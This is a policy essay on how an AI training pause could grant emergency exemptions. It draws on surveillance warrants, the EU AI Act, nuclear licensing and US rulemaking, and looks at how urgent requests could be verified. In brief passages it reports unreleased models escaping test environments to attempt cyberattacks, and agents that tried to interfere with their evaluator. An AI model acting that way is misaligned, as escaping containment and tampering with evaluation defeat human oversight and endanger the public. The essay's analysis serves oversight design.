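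Measuring actual damage is more reliable than forecasting it, but slower. If training took nine days and could begin only after a 48-hour blackout, the model would be ready on day 11 at the earliest. Acting on a forecast could save some of that time. But Rothamsted had past seasons to compare with and its forecasts still could not distinguish 2020 from 2024, and nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks on power grids. For now, a treaty would probably do better to require observed damage and speed up the paperwork.

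Unlike aphids, people can respond to a published threshold. An attacker might keep the blackout just below a million households, and a government that wanted the model might be slow to restore the power. The treaty's members could keep the exact number confidential to hinder attackers, but the victim's government would presumably know it, so someone else should measure the blackout.

Passing the threshold should not by itself authorise the run, because a blackout is evidence of an emergency but not of the model's safety. The treaty's inspectors would have to accept the developer's security before the trigger could take effect.

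## Acting first and seeking approval within days: surveillance warrants and the EU AI Act

Even if governments had agreed the terms of a defensive training run in advance, the developer would still have to wait for somebody to confirm the emergency. Surveillance law avoids this wait by letting an official act at once and having an independent judge decide soon afterwards whether the official was right. The ozone treaty's notification rule for methyl bromide also allows action before review, but a country that misuses it risks little more than guidance for next time. If a judge refuses to approve emergency surveillance, the investigators must stop and may lose the use of what they have collected.

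### Seven days to reach an American court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) governs spying inside the United States on foreign powers and their agents. Investigators normally need an order from a special court before they begin. According to the text of the law published by FindLaw, the Attorney General alone can authorise surveillance in an emergency after reasonably concluding that there is no time to get an order, even with due diligence, and that the facts would justify one. The Attorney General must tell a judge at the time of the decision and submit a full application within seven days.

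The surveillance must end when the investigators have what they wanted, when the judge refuses, or after seven days without an order, whichever comes first, so delay by the court cannot prolong it. The text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing service, sets the same limit for emergency physical searches. When the US Congress passed FISA in 1978, it allowed only 24 hours. Seven days gives officials time to prepare a proper application, but a short operation can now be over before a judge has read anything about it.

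After a refusal, the government cannot use the information in court or any other official proceeding. It cannot use or disclose information about Americans in any other way without their consent, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves. The Attorney General also assesses whether agencies obey these limits, which is awkward because the same official authorised the surveillance.

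The emergency clause does not require agencies to destroy the material. FISA is stricter when a foreigner whom an agency is already watching abroad enters the United States. The agency can keep watching for up to 72 hours if a gap in surveillance would endanger someone's life. If it doesn't get approval, it cannot keep the information, with the same exception for threats to life.

A ban on use is fairly easy to enforce in a courtroom, where a defence lawyer can object to the evidence, but much harder to enforce inside an intelligence agency, where an analyst may already have acted on what the surveillance revealed. In the blog post *USA Freedumber Weakens FISC’s Authority over Abuse of Emergency Queries* (2014), emptywheel calls a similar ban covering business records "pathetic".

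### Three working days in Britain

A British interception warrant normally takes effect only after a minister has issued it and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, has approved it. The same commissioners approve warrants for hacking into phones and computers, known as equipment interference. An urgent warrant takes effect immediately, and the commissioner has until the end of the third working day after it is issued to decide whether to approve it. A warrant issued on a Friday can therefore run until Wednesday without approval, and one issued on the Thursday before Easter can run for a week.

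If the commissioner refuses, the warrant lapses and nobody can renew it, according to the text published by GUARDINT, a research project on surveillance oversight. Under the UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the people carrying out the warrant must then stop as soon as they reasonably can. The commissioner can order them to destroy the material or let them keep it on conditions. This is more flexible than the American rule, and a judge makes the choice instead of the official who started the surveillance.

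UK officials who act first under an urgent interception warrant lose the chance to have a refusal reconsidered. In ordinary cases, they can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the judicial commissioners, to reconsider.

The commissioner's office, IPCO, counted 3,058 interception warrants in its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), of which 264 (9 percent) were urgent. Of 3,028 equipment interference warrants, 565 (19 percent) were urgent. Commissioners refused one interception warrant and eight equipment interference warrants, about 0.15 percent of those they considered. IPCO does not say how many of the nine were urgent, but even if all were, commissioners would have refused only about 1 percent of urgent warrants. They also refused few applications in 2023 and earlier years, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s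 2023 Annual Report* (2025).

Almost one in five is a high share for an exception, but it does not prove abuse, because some police work, such as finding a kidnap victim, is nearly always urgent. Requests for communications data, the records of who contacted whom and when, are a clearer warning that overusing an urgent process can slow it down. Public authorities were marking a growing number of these requests as "Priority 2", a grade meant only for urgent operational needs. The increase strained IPCO's resources, and it had to work with the authorities to deal with it.

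### What a refusal rate of 0.15 percent can mean

A very low refusal rate could result from officials applying carefully or from judges approving almost anything. Suppose a fraction b of applications should be refused, and judges refuse a fraction c of those while approving all the others. The refusal rate is then b × c. A rate of 0.15 percent could mean that 0.15 percent of applications should have been refused and judges refused them all, or that 15 percent should have been refused and judges refused one in a hundred of them.

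Other British figures make the second extreme less likely. In 2024 the commissioners refused 13 applications across all their powers but asked for more information in 93 cases, and most of those applicants then supplied enough or revised the request. The pattern is stronger for communications data, where IPCO's staff made 320,539 decisions. They rejected 65 applications and returned 29,129, or one in eleven, for more work. The most common reason was that the applicant had not shown that the request was necessary.

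Weak applications may also fail before they reach a judge. The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016), an earlier watchdog, reported 64 occasions when senior officials or ministers asked for more information before approving a warrant, and six when a minister refused one. These figures include changes and renewals as well as new applications.

So someone does read the applications, but it is harder to know whether they reach the right answers, because an application that comes back for a second look may be better worded without being better justified. The commissioners also review warrants on the principles of judicial review, which alone would keep refusals low because they ask whether the decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether they would have made it themselves.

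Sending an application back for more work is also less useful once the activity has started. The reviewer can ask questions, but the surveillance continues in the meantime, and a refusal means stopping an operation already under way.

The members of an AI pause would learn very little from the refusal rate, because there would be so few emergency requests. If reviewers refused one request in ten on average, there would be a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) that they approved all of the first five. The members could learn more by giving reviewers practice applications with deliberate flaws, such as a false account of the damage or a badly secured building, and counting how many the reviewers caught, which would measure c directly.

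### Urgent use under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to the use of AI systems, though not to their training. A "high-risk" system must pass a conformity assessment before anyone sells it or puts it into use. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. Many uses in policing and critical infrastructure count as high-risk.

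*Article 46*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, lets a national regulator provisionally authorise a particular system for a limited period while the assessment is still under way. The regulator must have exceptional reasons of public security, or be protecting life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The assessment must continue without undue delay.

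In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without even this authorisation. They must request it during or after use, without undue delay, but the Act sets no deadline in hours. If the regulator refuses, they must immediately stop using the system and discard all results and outputs.

The regulator can grant the authorisation only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. An emergency therefore changes the order of events but not the standard. The same is true under FISA, where the facts must justify an ordinary order, whereas the FDA accepts weaker evidence in an emergency. The European rule is a better model for the security of a training run, but it may be slower than it appears, because a regulator must do much of the assessment before it can properly reach this conclusion. A regulator that decides in an afternoon has probably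 relied on the developer's word.

The regulator must then inform the other member states and the European Commission, who have 15 calendar days to object. If nobody does, the authorisation counts as justified. If another state or the Commission objects, the Commission consults the government and the companies involved, then decides whether the authorisation is justified. If it isn't, the national regulator must withdraw it.

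An objecting EU state has to persuade the Commission, so it has less power than it would on the UN's North Korea committee, where one member can block an aid shipment. A pause led by the United States and China would have no obvious equivalent of the Commission, because neither would readily let a third party decide what the other could train. Governments also don't have to share sensitive police data when they notify an authorisation, so other states may know too little to object. Secrecy would be a greater problem in an AI emergency involving a cyberattack.

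The rule on live facial recognition is stricter. Except for a few purposes, Article 5 of the Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Police normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an urgent case they can start first but must request authorisation within 24 hours, according to the text of Article 5(3) published by Prighter, a compliance firm. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data, results and outputs. Under the European Commission's *Recital 35*, an explanatory passage of the Act, police should limit urgent use to the absolute minimum and explain why they could not have asked earlier.

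The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change either emergency procedure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans to Article 5 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The 24-hour rule has applied since February 2025. Article 46 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Until the requirements apply, nobody needs Article 46's exception from the check on them, so there will be no useful record of how the article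 works for at least another year.

### How far a training run gets before the decision

An order to stop works well for surveillance and facial recognition because it prevents the harm that each further day of use would do, but a training run may finish before anyone can give the order. The table applies several deadlines to the earlier example of a defensive run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, using the same chips at the same speed.

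| Time until the decision | Progress on 10,000 chips | Progress on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 11% | Finished after 21 hours |
| 3 days | 34% | Finished |
| 5 days | 57% | Finished |
| 7 days | 80% | Finished |

The slower cluster would have passed the treaty's limit long before the surveillance court had to answer under the seven-day American deadline. The faster cluster would have finished training the model before any of these deadlines.

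Approving the computing in instalments, as with a provisional permission, would work better than a limit in days. The developer could start at once but would have to pause at, say, 10^24 FLOP until reviewers approved the rest. The slower cluster would reach that point in 70 hours and the faster one in seven hours. If the reviewers refused, the unapproved model would have used no more computing than the treaty already allows with the inspectors' consent.

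This would also limit what anybody gained by starting early. On the faster cluster, an early start saves at most seven hours, so its owner might as well wait for permission. On the slower cluster, it could save almost three days, which might matter a great deal during a blackout.

### Whether anyone can verify that the weights are gone

For a training run, discarding the results would mean deleting the model's weights, including every copy saved along the way. Inspectors can easily watch an engineer delete a file, but it is hard for them to prove that no other copy exists. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it elsewhere in under seven minutes.

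Verification would therefore have to begin before training did. Inspectors could cut the building's outside connections, record every storage device that went in or out, and log each saved copy of the weights. If approval were refused, they could destroy the drives. If the developer stored the weights only in encrypted form and the inspectors held part of the key, destroying that part would also make every encrypted copy unreadable. But the chips need readable weights during training, and an insider might capture them there. The inspectors' confidence that no usable copy remained would therefore be limited by how well they had controlled the building throughout.

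The technical body in MIRI's draft might also hold copies, and a refusal would require it to delete them. A government that suspected a rival of the original attack would want proof of the deletion, and would have the same difficulty getting it.

Even after complete deletion, the developer would still have the code and data, and could train the model again in nine days if it could use the chips. Deletion is therefore useful only while inspectors continue to watch the chips.

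It is also a weak punishment. The run would use about 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $4 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Losing that much would hardly matter to a government in a real emergency or to a large company falsely claiming one.

### What remains after deletion

Suppose the government started using the model before the reviewers refused approval, and engineers had already repaired flaws it found in the power grid's software. Read literally, the EU's rule would require the government to discard these results, but it would be absurd to put the flaws back. The American exception for threats to life and the British commissioner's power to set conditions are both more sensible here. Reviewers could let the grid keep its repairs but order the developer to delete the weights and any stored answers, because developers can recover some of a model's abilities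 by training a second model to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation.

A large run can teach engineers which methods work and which mixture of data is best, and nobody can delete that knowledge. They could use it in their next model without declaring it, perhaps without remembering where it came from. A court can exclude tainted evidence because somebody has to present it there, but developers can use an idea without presenting it to anyone.

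A treaty could limit what developers learn from any run that starts before approval by allowing only familiar training methods from a list, like the one in MIRI's draft. Developers would still learn how well those methods work at a larger scale, which may be the most valuable result for some of them.

A developer could profit from a run it expected reviewers to refuse if the lessons were worth more than the $4 million of wasted computing. Deletion would therefore need a further penalty, such as losing the right to start before approval for several years or losing part of an ordinary training allowance. The penalty should depend on whether the applicant told the truth, because otherwise a government facing a real attack might hesitate to use the procedure for fear that reviewers would later disagree with its judgment.

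## Checking whether the applicant caused the emergency: nuclear licences and US rulemaking

An emergency can be real but self-created, meaning that it is urgent only because the applicant failed to apply, plan or look for alternatives in time. US surveillance law partly addresses this with a test of whether officials could have obtained an order with due diligence. The rules for nuclear power plants go further and require the applicant to explain why it could not have avoided the emergency. US courts ask much the same of government agencies that issue regulations without first consulting the public.

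### Changing a reactor's licence in a hurry

A reactor's licence sets detailed limits on how the plant can run, including how long it can operate while a piece of safety equipment is broken. An operator that wants to change a limit applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The relevant regulation, 10 CFR 50.91 (published by FindLaw), provides two faster alternatives to the ordinary procedure.

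| Route | When it applies | Public notice before the decision | When the NRC refuses the fast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most changes | 30 days for comments | Not applicable |
| Exigent, paragraph (a)(6) | The NRC must act too quickly to allow 30 days | At least two weeks, or a notice in local media | The operator did not try its best to apply in time, in order to create the urgency |
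| Emergency, paragraph (a)(5) | Delay would force the plant to shut down or cut its power, or stop it from restarting or raising its power | None | The operator abused the rule by applying late and so created the emergency |

On both fast routes, operators have to explain why the urgency arose and why they could not avoid it. Read literally, the exigent test catches only operators that applied late on purpose. The emergency test also refers to abuse, but it seems broad enough to catch carelessness. A stricter test makes sense on the emergency route, because the public cannot comment until after the decision.

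A broken generator shows how the test might work. Nearly every US nuclear plant relies on diesel generators for on-site backup power, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Suppose one fails, and the licence allows ten days for repairs before the reactor must shut down, but a new part will take three weeks to arrive. The operator has a good explanation if its engineers had no warning, but if they reported the worn part in the maintenance log eight months earlier, it could have ordered a replacement then. The log is good evidence because the engineers wrote it before anyone had a reason to claim an emergency.

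The NRC's definition of an emergency covers surprisingly mild situations. A reactor is usually safest when it is off, so delay mainly means losing electricity and money. The NRC can be this lenient because neither fast route lowers the safety standard. Both are only for changes with "no significant hazards consideration", which means no significant increase in the risk from known kinds of accident, no new kind of accident, and no significant loss of safety margin. If a change fails this standard, the NRC has to offer a hearing before it decides, even in an emergency, unless the public is in imminent danger.

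The comment period lasts 30 days, but the NRC normally waits 60 days after publishing a notice before it changes a licence, according to the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. It can act sooner if circumstances change and waiting would force a shutdown. In the Federal Register (2015), the NRC said it expected to do this "very infrequently".

An operator may also be able to exceed the licence limit without having it changed. Under the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, the agency can temporarily choose not to enforce a limit if enforcement would cause a shutdown with no safety benefit. The breach must be unanticipated, so part of the same test applies. An AI treaty with several fast routes to approval would need the test in all of them, or an applicant that failed it on one could try another.

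The wording of 50.91 given here was current in January 2025, but it may change because an executive order requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale.

### Rules without public comment

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency must normally publish a proposal and consider the public's comments before issuing a binding rule. It can skip these steps for "good cause" if they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency makes this finding itself and publishes its reasons with the rule. It often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and accepts comments afterwards.

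The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has counted how often this happens. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), agencies issued 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Major rules are mostly those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. GAO found 128 that agencies had issued as interim or direct final rules without a prior proposal, or about 11 percent. (A direct final rule takes effect on a set date unless somebody objects.)

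Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim rules, often giving more than one reason. They said that prior consultation would be contrary to the public interest for 75 rules, impracticable for 53 and unnecessary for 13. "Contrary to the public interest" usually refers to an emergency or a threat to safety, and "impracticable" to a deadline. GAO did not judge whether the reasons were good.

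In an earlier count, GAO found that about 35 percent of the 568 major rules from 2003 to 2010 had no prior proposal. The later count left out other kinds of rule that can skip consultation, so the drop to 11 percent does not show that agencies became more restrained.

Agencies issued 45 of the 128 rules in 2020 and 24 in 2021, during the pandemic, compared with no more than ten in a normal year. The number then fell, so the exception did not become a routine loophole in that period. Individual rules were slower to disappear. Agencies asked for comments on all but one of the interim rules, but never replaced 64 of them with a final version.

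### How long an agency can wait

In 2018 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, rejected an agency's claim of an emergency that the agency had itself created. Congress had ordered agencies to raise their fines to keep up with inflation. In December 2016 the road safety agency NHTSA raised the fine for carmakers that miss fuel economy standards, but then postponed the increase three times. In 2017 it suspended the increase indefinitely, and justified not consulting the public by arguing that the increase was about to take effect.

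The increase was imminent only because the third postponement was running out. The judges reasoned that if this counted as good cause, any agency could avoid consultation by waiting until the day before a deadline. They also rejected the argument that the suspension harmed nobody, since a lack of harm does not make consultation impracticable.

Courts have also accepted real emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) describes a 1995 case in which the Federal Aviation Administration had issued safety rules for helicopters in Hawaii without consultation, after seven fatal accidents in nine months. The appeals court upheld the agency's decision. The accidents were documented, and the agency had not caused the urgency by delaying until a deadline was near.

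There is no fixed limit on how long an agency can wait. The Congressional Research Service cites decisions in which delays of six to eight months, and in one case two years, undermined the claim of an emergency. But in 2022 the Supreme Court accepted two months as a reasonable time to prepare an emergency rule on COVID-19. Judges have also been more sympathetic when an unexpected court ruling forced an agency to hurry.

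### The exception since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump directed agencies to use the good cause exception to repeal regulations they considered unlawful. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) report in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that few agencies have used the exception on that ground so far. But they cite an estimate that agencies skipped consultation for about 31 percent of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025. This figure includes minor rules, so it is not comparable with GAO's 11 percent.

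One of the disputed rules restricted licences for foreign truck and bus drivers living in the United States. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration issued it on 29 September 2025, with immediate effect. The agency argued that the drivers were a danger and that advance notice would set off a rush for licences.

In *Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2025), the D.C. Circuit court suspended the rule on 10 November and extended the suspension three days later. The majority thought the agency had probably failed to show good cause. By the agency's own figures, these drivers held about 5 percent of commercial licences but were involved in about 0.2 percent of fatal crashes. Judge Henderson dissented, pointing out that the number of new licences had nearly doubled in the month before an earlier change in the rules.

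The agency then issued a final rule in February 2026 with no substantive changes, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Land Line's *D.C. Circuit denies emergency motion over non-domiciled CDL rule* (2026) reports that the court voted two to one in May not to suspend the final rule. The case against the original rule was still on hold in June, according to a court filing by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2026). The challengers had delayed the rule by about four months, but the court had made no final ruling on whether there had been an emergency.

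Henderson's argument about a rush matters for AI because if a treaty body announced in January that it would lower the training limit in July, developers would have a strong reason to start large runs in the spring. US courts accepted a similar argument for oil price controls in the 1970s, because companies can change prices overnight, but rejected it for construction projects, which take longer to plan. A developer with idle chips and finished code is more like the oil companies. The risk of a rush is a good reason to let an official tighten a limit without notice, as MIRI's draft does, but it does not help an applicant who wants to train above the limit.

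### Judging the claim before or after

The NRC examines an operator's explanation for the emergency before it changes the licence. An agency that skips public comment on a rule decides for itself whether its reason is good enough, and nobody outside the government has to review that decision unless someone sues.

By then the agency may already have what it wanted. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency postponed deadlines for oil and gas companies to cut methane emissions. Environmental groups sued, but the agency took comments and issued a final rule in December, and the court dismissed the first case as moot. Hart-Curran and Kranz point out that the companies got their delay whether or not the agency had good cause. Courts can also treat an agency's failure to consult people beforehand as harmless if it consults them later.

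The truck drivers got a much faster answer, but their rule was still in force for six weeks, far longer than a nine-day training run. A pause authority would therefore have to judge the applicant's excuse for the emergency before approving a run, as the NRC does.

Lawsuits have the advantage of involving someone with a reason to look for flaws in the case for an emergency. The truckers' lawyers could use the agency's own crash figures against it. On the NRC's emergency route, the operator's critics can ask for a hearing only after the decision. An AI treaty could combine the two approaches by having reviewers decide in advance while a second official, with access to the same records, argues that the applicant could have avoided the emergency.

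### Testing an AI developer or a state

Reviewers would need to establish when the applicant learned of the danger, when it would have received a decision if it had applied through the ordinary procedure then, and when it needed the model. If that decision would have come in time, the applicant could have avoided the emergency procedure.

In the earlier illustration, the body meets once a year and needs three months to review an application. A government with at least 15 months' warning could always have obtained an ordinary decision in time, but not with less than three months' warning. With K months' warning, where K is between 3 and 15, the chance that it could have done so is (K − 3)/12, which is 50 percent for nine months.

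In a real case, reviewers could check the dates instead of using this formula, but the formula shows that a slow ordinary procedure gives applicants an excuse for applying late. If the body met every two months, anyone with five months' warning could have applied in time.

Dated risk assessments would be the best evidence of when the applicant knew about the threat. A report that identifies the flaw the attackers later used should count, but a general warning should not, because every government knows that hackers might attack its power grid someday. The applicant could deposit a digital fingerprint of each assessment with the treaty's technical body on the day it was written. The fingerprint would not reveal the contents, but it would let reviewers check later that nobody had altered the document.

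Relying on these assessments could discourage governments from writing them, because a government that never looked for flaws could truthfully say it knew of none. The treaty should therefore require assessments on a fixed schedule. If an assessment is missing, reviewers could assume that the applicant knew, from the date it was due, whatever a competent assessment would have found.

Earlier applications can count for or against the applicant. A developer that asked to train nearly the same model last year for commercial use may be presenting an old plan as an emergency. If a government applied through the ordinary procedure eight months ago and is still waiting, the treaty body caused the delay.

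Compute reservations are useful evidence because large clusters are hard to obtain at short notice. If a developer booked 10,000 chips a month before the attack began, to use for nine days, reviewers should ask what the booking was for. The booking may have an innocent explanation, such as a permitted run that the developer cancelled to free the chips, or a reserve that the government keeps for emergencies. The developer's training code and data orders from the same month should show which explanation is true.

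The test would be harder to apply to a state than to a company. A national regulator can order a company to hand over its records, but the most important warnings about an attack may be secret intelligence, which no government would show to a rival. The state should still be held responsible for what its own agencies and grid operators knew. Otherwise it could apply through a developer that had heard no warning before the power failed.

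The NRC's penalty would also be too harsh for some AI emergencies. A careless operator sent back to the ordinary procedure loses money while the reactor stays off, but if a treaty body did the same to a careless government during a blackout, hospitals would stay without power. Reviewers should be able to approve a safe and necessary training run even when the government is at fault, and cut its ordinary training allowance afterwards. If the government created the emergency on purpose to get the model, another member could train the model, keep the weights, and give the grid's engineers only the repairs.

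## Whether an urgent request to train an AI model can be checked

A reviewer would need to settle five questions before approving an urgent training run: whether the threat is real, whether it will do harm before the ordinary review reaches a decision, whether the new model would be ready and useful in time, whether an existing model could do the job, and whether the applicant caused the emergency. Outsiders can find out a good deal about each, but governments will want to keep some of the evidence secret, and nobody can know some of the answers until the model exists.

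| Question | What an international reviewer could see | What the applicant might keep secret | What nobody can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the threat real? | Power cuts, hospital admissions, samples of malicious software | Who is attacking, and how the government found out | Whether the attackers can do worse |
| Will harm come before the ordinary decision? | The damage so far and the calendar of meetings | Intercepted plans for the next attack | When the attackers will act |
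| Would the new model be ready and useful in time? | The chips, the code and the planned size of the run | Details of the systems the model has to protect | How well the finished model will work |
| Could an existing model do the job? | Test results for models that anyone can use | Stronger models that a company or government has not released | How much more an old model could do with further training |
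| Did the applicant cause the delay? | Earlier applications, dated risk assessments, chip bookings | Warnings from its own spies | Whether an earlier application would have succeeded |

The request to train a model to defend a failing power grid is fairly easy to check because the damage is visible. Suppose the government applies on the second day of the blackout, and the run would again take nine days on 10,000 chips.

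### Is the grid under attack?

Satellites can photograph which cities are dark at night, and grid operators in neighbouring countries would notice if electricity stopped flowing across the border. It is harder to establish that a cyberattack caused the blackout, because a storm or poor maintenance can also bring down a grid, and a government that badly wanted to train the model could switch off the power itself. Reviewers would need records from the grid's control computers and a copy of the malicious software. The government could forge these, but forging consistent records from hundreds of substations within a few days would be difficult, especially if private companies run some of them.

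The reviewers do not need to know who the attackers are, because the grid needs the same repairs whoever broke in. Their identity is often the most secret part of the evidence, since it may come from an informant. If the application leaves it out, the United States and China also never have to vote on an accusation against themselves.

### How close a danger has to be

The second question, whether the need is urgent, is easy to answer during a blackout, because people are already without power and the next annual meeting may be months away. It is much harder to answer when a government asks to train a model to defend against an attack it only expects. The treaty then has to define how near a danger must be, as several American proposals from 2026 try to do. Those proposals aim to stop dangerous models, while an exemption would allow a model to be trained, but the drafting problem is much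 the same.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and it defines "imminent" as "present or impending".

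As written, this definition requires the risk to be near, but not the harm. A model that might help someone build a weapon three years from now arguably presents a risk today, so it could meet the test. The bill gives no number of days and no minimum probability.

A draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October, has a similar threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that it would also limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks. But the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*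 (Hashim, 2026). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. A treaty body deciding on an exemption would have to weigh both harms.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A supporter quoted there instead describes it as a power for when a serious incident occurs. An incident is easier to verify than a potential harm, but waiting for one may mean acting only after harm has begun.

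*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act largely avoids the problem by requiring approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would give the commerce secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

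Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that proposals like these assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe. The criticism is fair, but a vague definition does less damage in a law for halting models than in rules for approving training. If the commerce secretary wrongly stops a model under the July bill, the first order ends within 45 days and the developer has lost time and money. A treaty body that wrongly approves a training run leaves behind a model that should not have been trained.

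An exemption therefore needs a narrower test. It could require that serious harm is already happening, or will probably happen before the ordinary body could decide. Reviewers would then compare the expected date of the harm with the date of the ordinary decision, instead of arguing about what counts as "urgent". An applicant that only expected an attack would still have to show why it expected one so soon, and often the only evidence would be secret.

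The FRONTIER Act's rules on renewal are better than its definition. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. A similar rule would stop the Director-General in MIRI's draft from simply repeating an emergency change on day 31.

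According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill does not count lawful activity by the US government as a catastrophic risk. A treaty should not copy this exclusion, because governments would be among the most likely applicants for an emergency training run under a pause.

### Whether the model would arrive in time

If the review takes three days, training nine, and testing and installation another three, an application filed on day 2 of the blackout produces a working model on day 17. If engineers expect to restore power by day 21 without it, the model can shorten the blackout by at most four days, and reviewers should count only the harm from those four days. The model might also prevent another attack next year, but reviewers can consider that benefit under the ordinary procedure.

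Reviewers can check whether the chips are free and whether the code and data are ready. They should also ask what the engineers would do with the model's answers. A power company has to test each repair before installing it, because a faulty repair could cause another blackout. If existing tools have already found 500 flaws and engineers can install 20 repairs a day, they already have 25 days of work. A model that found more flaws would not restore the power any sooner. A model that identified the few flaws the attackers were using might, but the applicant should have to state that purpose.

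A small trial would provide some evidence of how well the finished model will work. The government could train an existing model further for the seven hours that MIRI's draft allows. Before the trial, the inspectors could hide 100 known flaws in a copy of the grid's software. If the existing model finds 40 of them and the retrained version finds 42, the trial gives little evidence that more training would help. If the retrained version finds 90, the government may not need the larger run. The case for a larger run is strongest when the retrained version is clearly better but still misses important flaws.

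The trial could be misleading, because some abilities may appear only in larger models. But it takes less than a day and also helps determine whether an existing model could do the job.

### What existing models already offer defenders

Under a pause, the best model for defending the grid might be one that the public cannot use. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. Axios reported on 8 July 2026 that the government had cleared a broad launch. A similar restricted release could give defenders a strong model without giving it to attackers, though OpenAI's partners were not necessarily security teams.

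Some evidence of what existing models can do in cybersecurity comes from their misbehaviour. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes several incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. A model that can break into a computer system can probably also help the system's owners find its weak points. This does not show that the model could protect a whole power grid, so reviewers would need to test it on the grid's own software.

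A reviewer cannot test a model that its owner keeps secret. The treaty could require each member to declare its strongest models, including unreleased ones, to the technical body and to say which it would lend in an emergency. The owner could keep the weights and let the victim's engineers use the model through a controlled connection. They could start within hours instead of waiting more than two weeks for a new model. The victim might refuse a rival's help, because using the model would reveal how its grid works. But if an ally offered an equally good model, the victim would find it hard to argue that it needed a new one.

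### Why a defensive model also helps attackers

Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. The defender has the harder job, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If the new model finds 95 of the 100 flaws in the grid's software and engineers repair them all, five remain. A thief who stole the model and used it on another country's unrepaired grid would have 95 flaws to exploit.

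The expected harm D from approving the run therefore includes the danger to every other grid with similar software. The government could reduce that danger by sharing the repairs with other grid operators before anyone could steal the model. But attackers can learn from each repair where the flaw was, so operators that were slow to install it would be in more danger.

A cybersecurity model may also be unusually hard to contain. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, mentions an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Training a model to find weaknesses in software could make it better at finding them in the software that confines it. The inspectors should require stricter containment for the grid model than for, say, a vaccine model of the same size.

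### When most requests are false

If most requests were false, even a fairly good reviewer would approve many false ones. Most might well be false, because claiming an emergency could be the only quick way to get permission for a large training run. The table shows how the mix of requests affects approvals, using an illustrative case in which only 10 percent of requests are genuine and a reviewer approves 90 percent of the genuine ones and 20 percent of the false ones.

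| | Genuine requests | False requests | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Approved by one reviewer | 9 | 18 | 33% |
| Approved by a second, independent reviewer as well | 8.1 | 3.6 | 69% |

Two-thirds of the runs approved by one reviewer would be for false emergencies. Requiring approval from a second reviewer with the same error rates would cut that share to 31 percent, but it would also raise the share of genuine requests refused from 10 percent to 19 percent.

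The calculation is simpler with odds. The starting odds that a request is genuine are 1 to 9. A reviewer is 4.5 times as likely to approve a genuine request as a false one (0.9 ÷ 0.2), so each independent approval multiplies the odds by 4.5. The odds rise to 0.5 after one approval (a probability of 33 percent) and 2.25 after two (69 percent).

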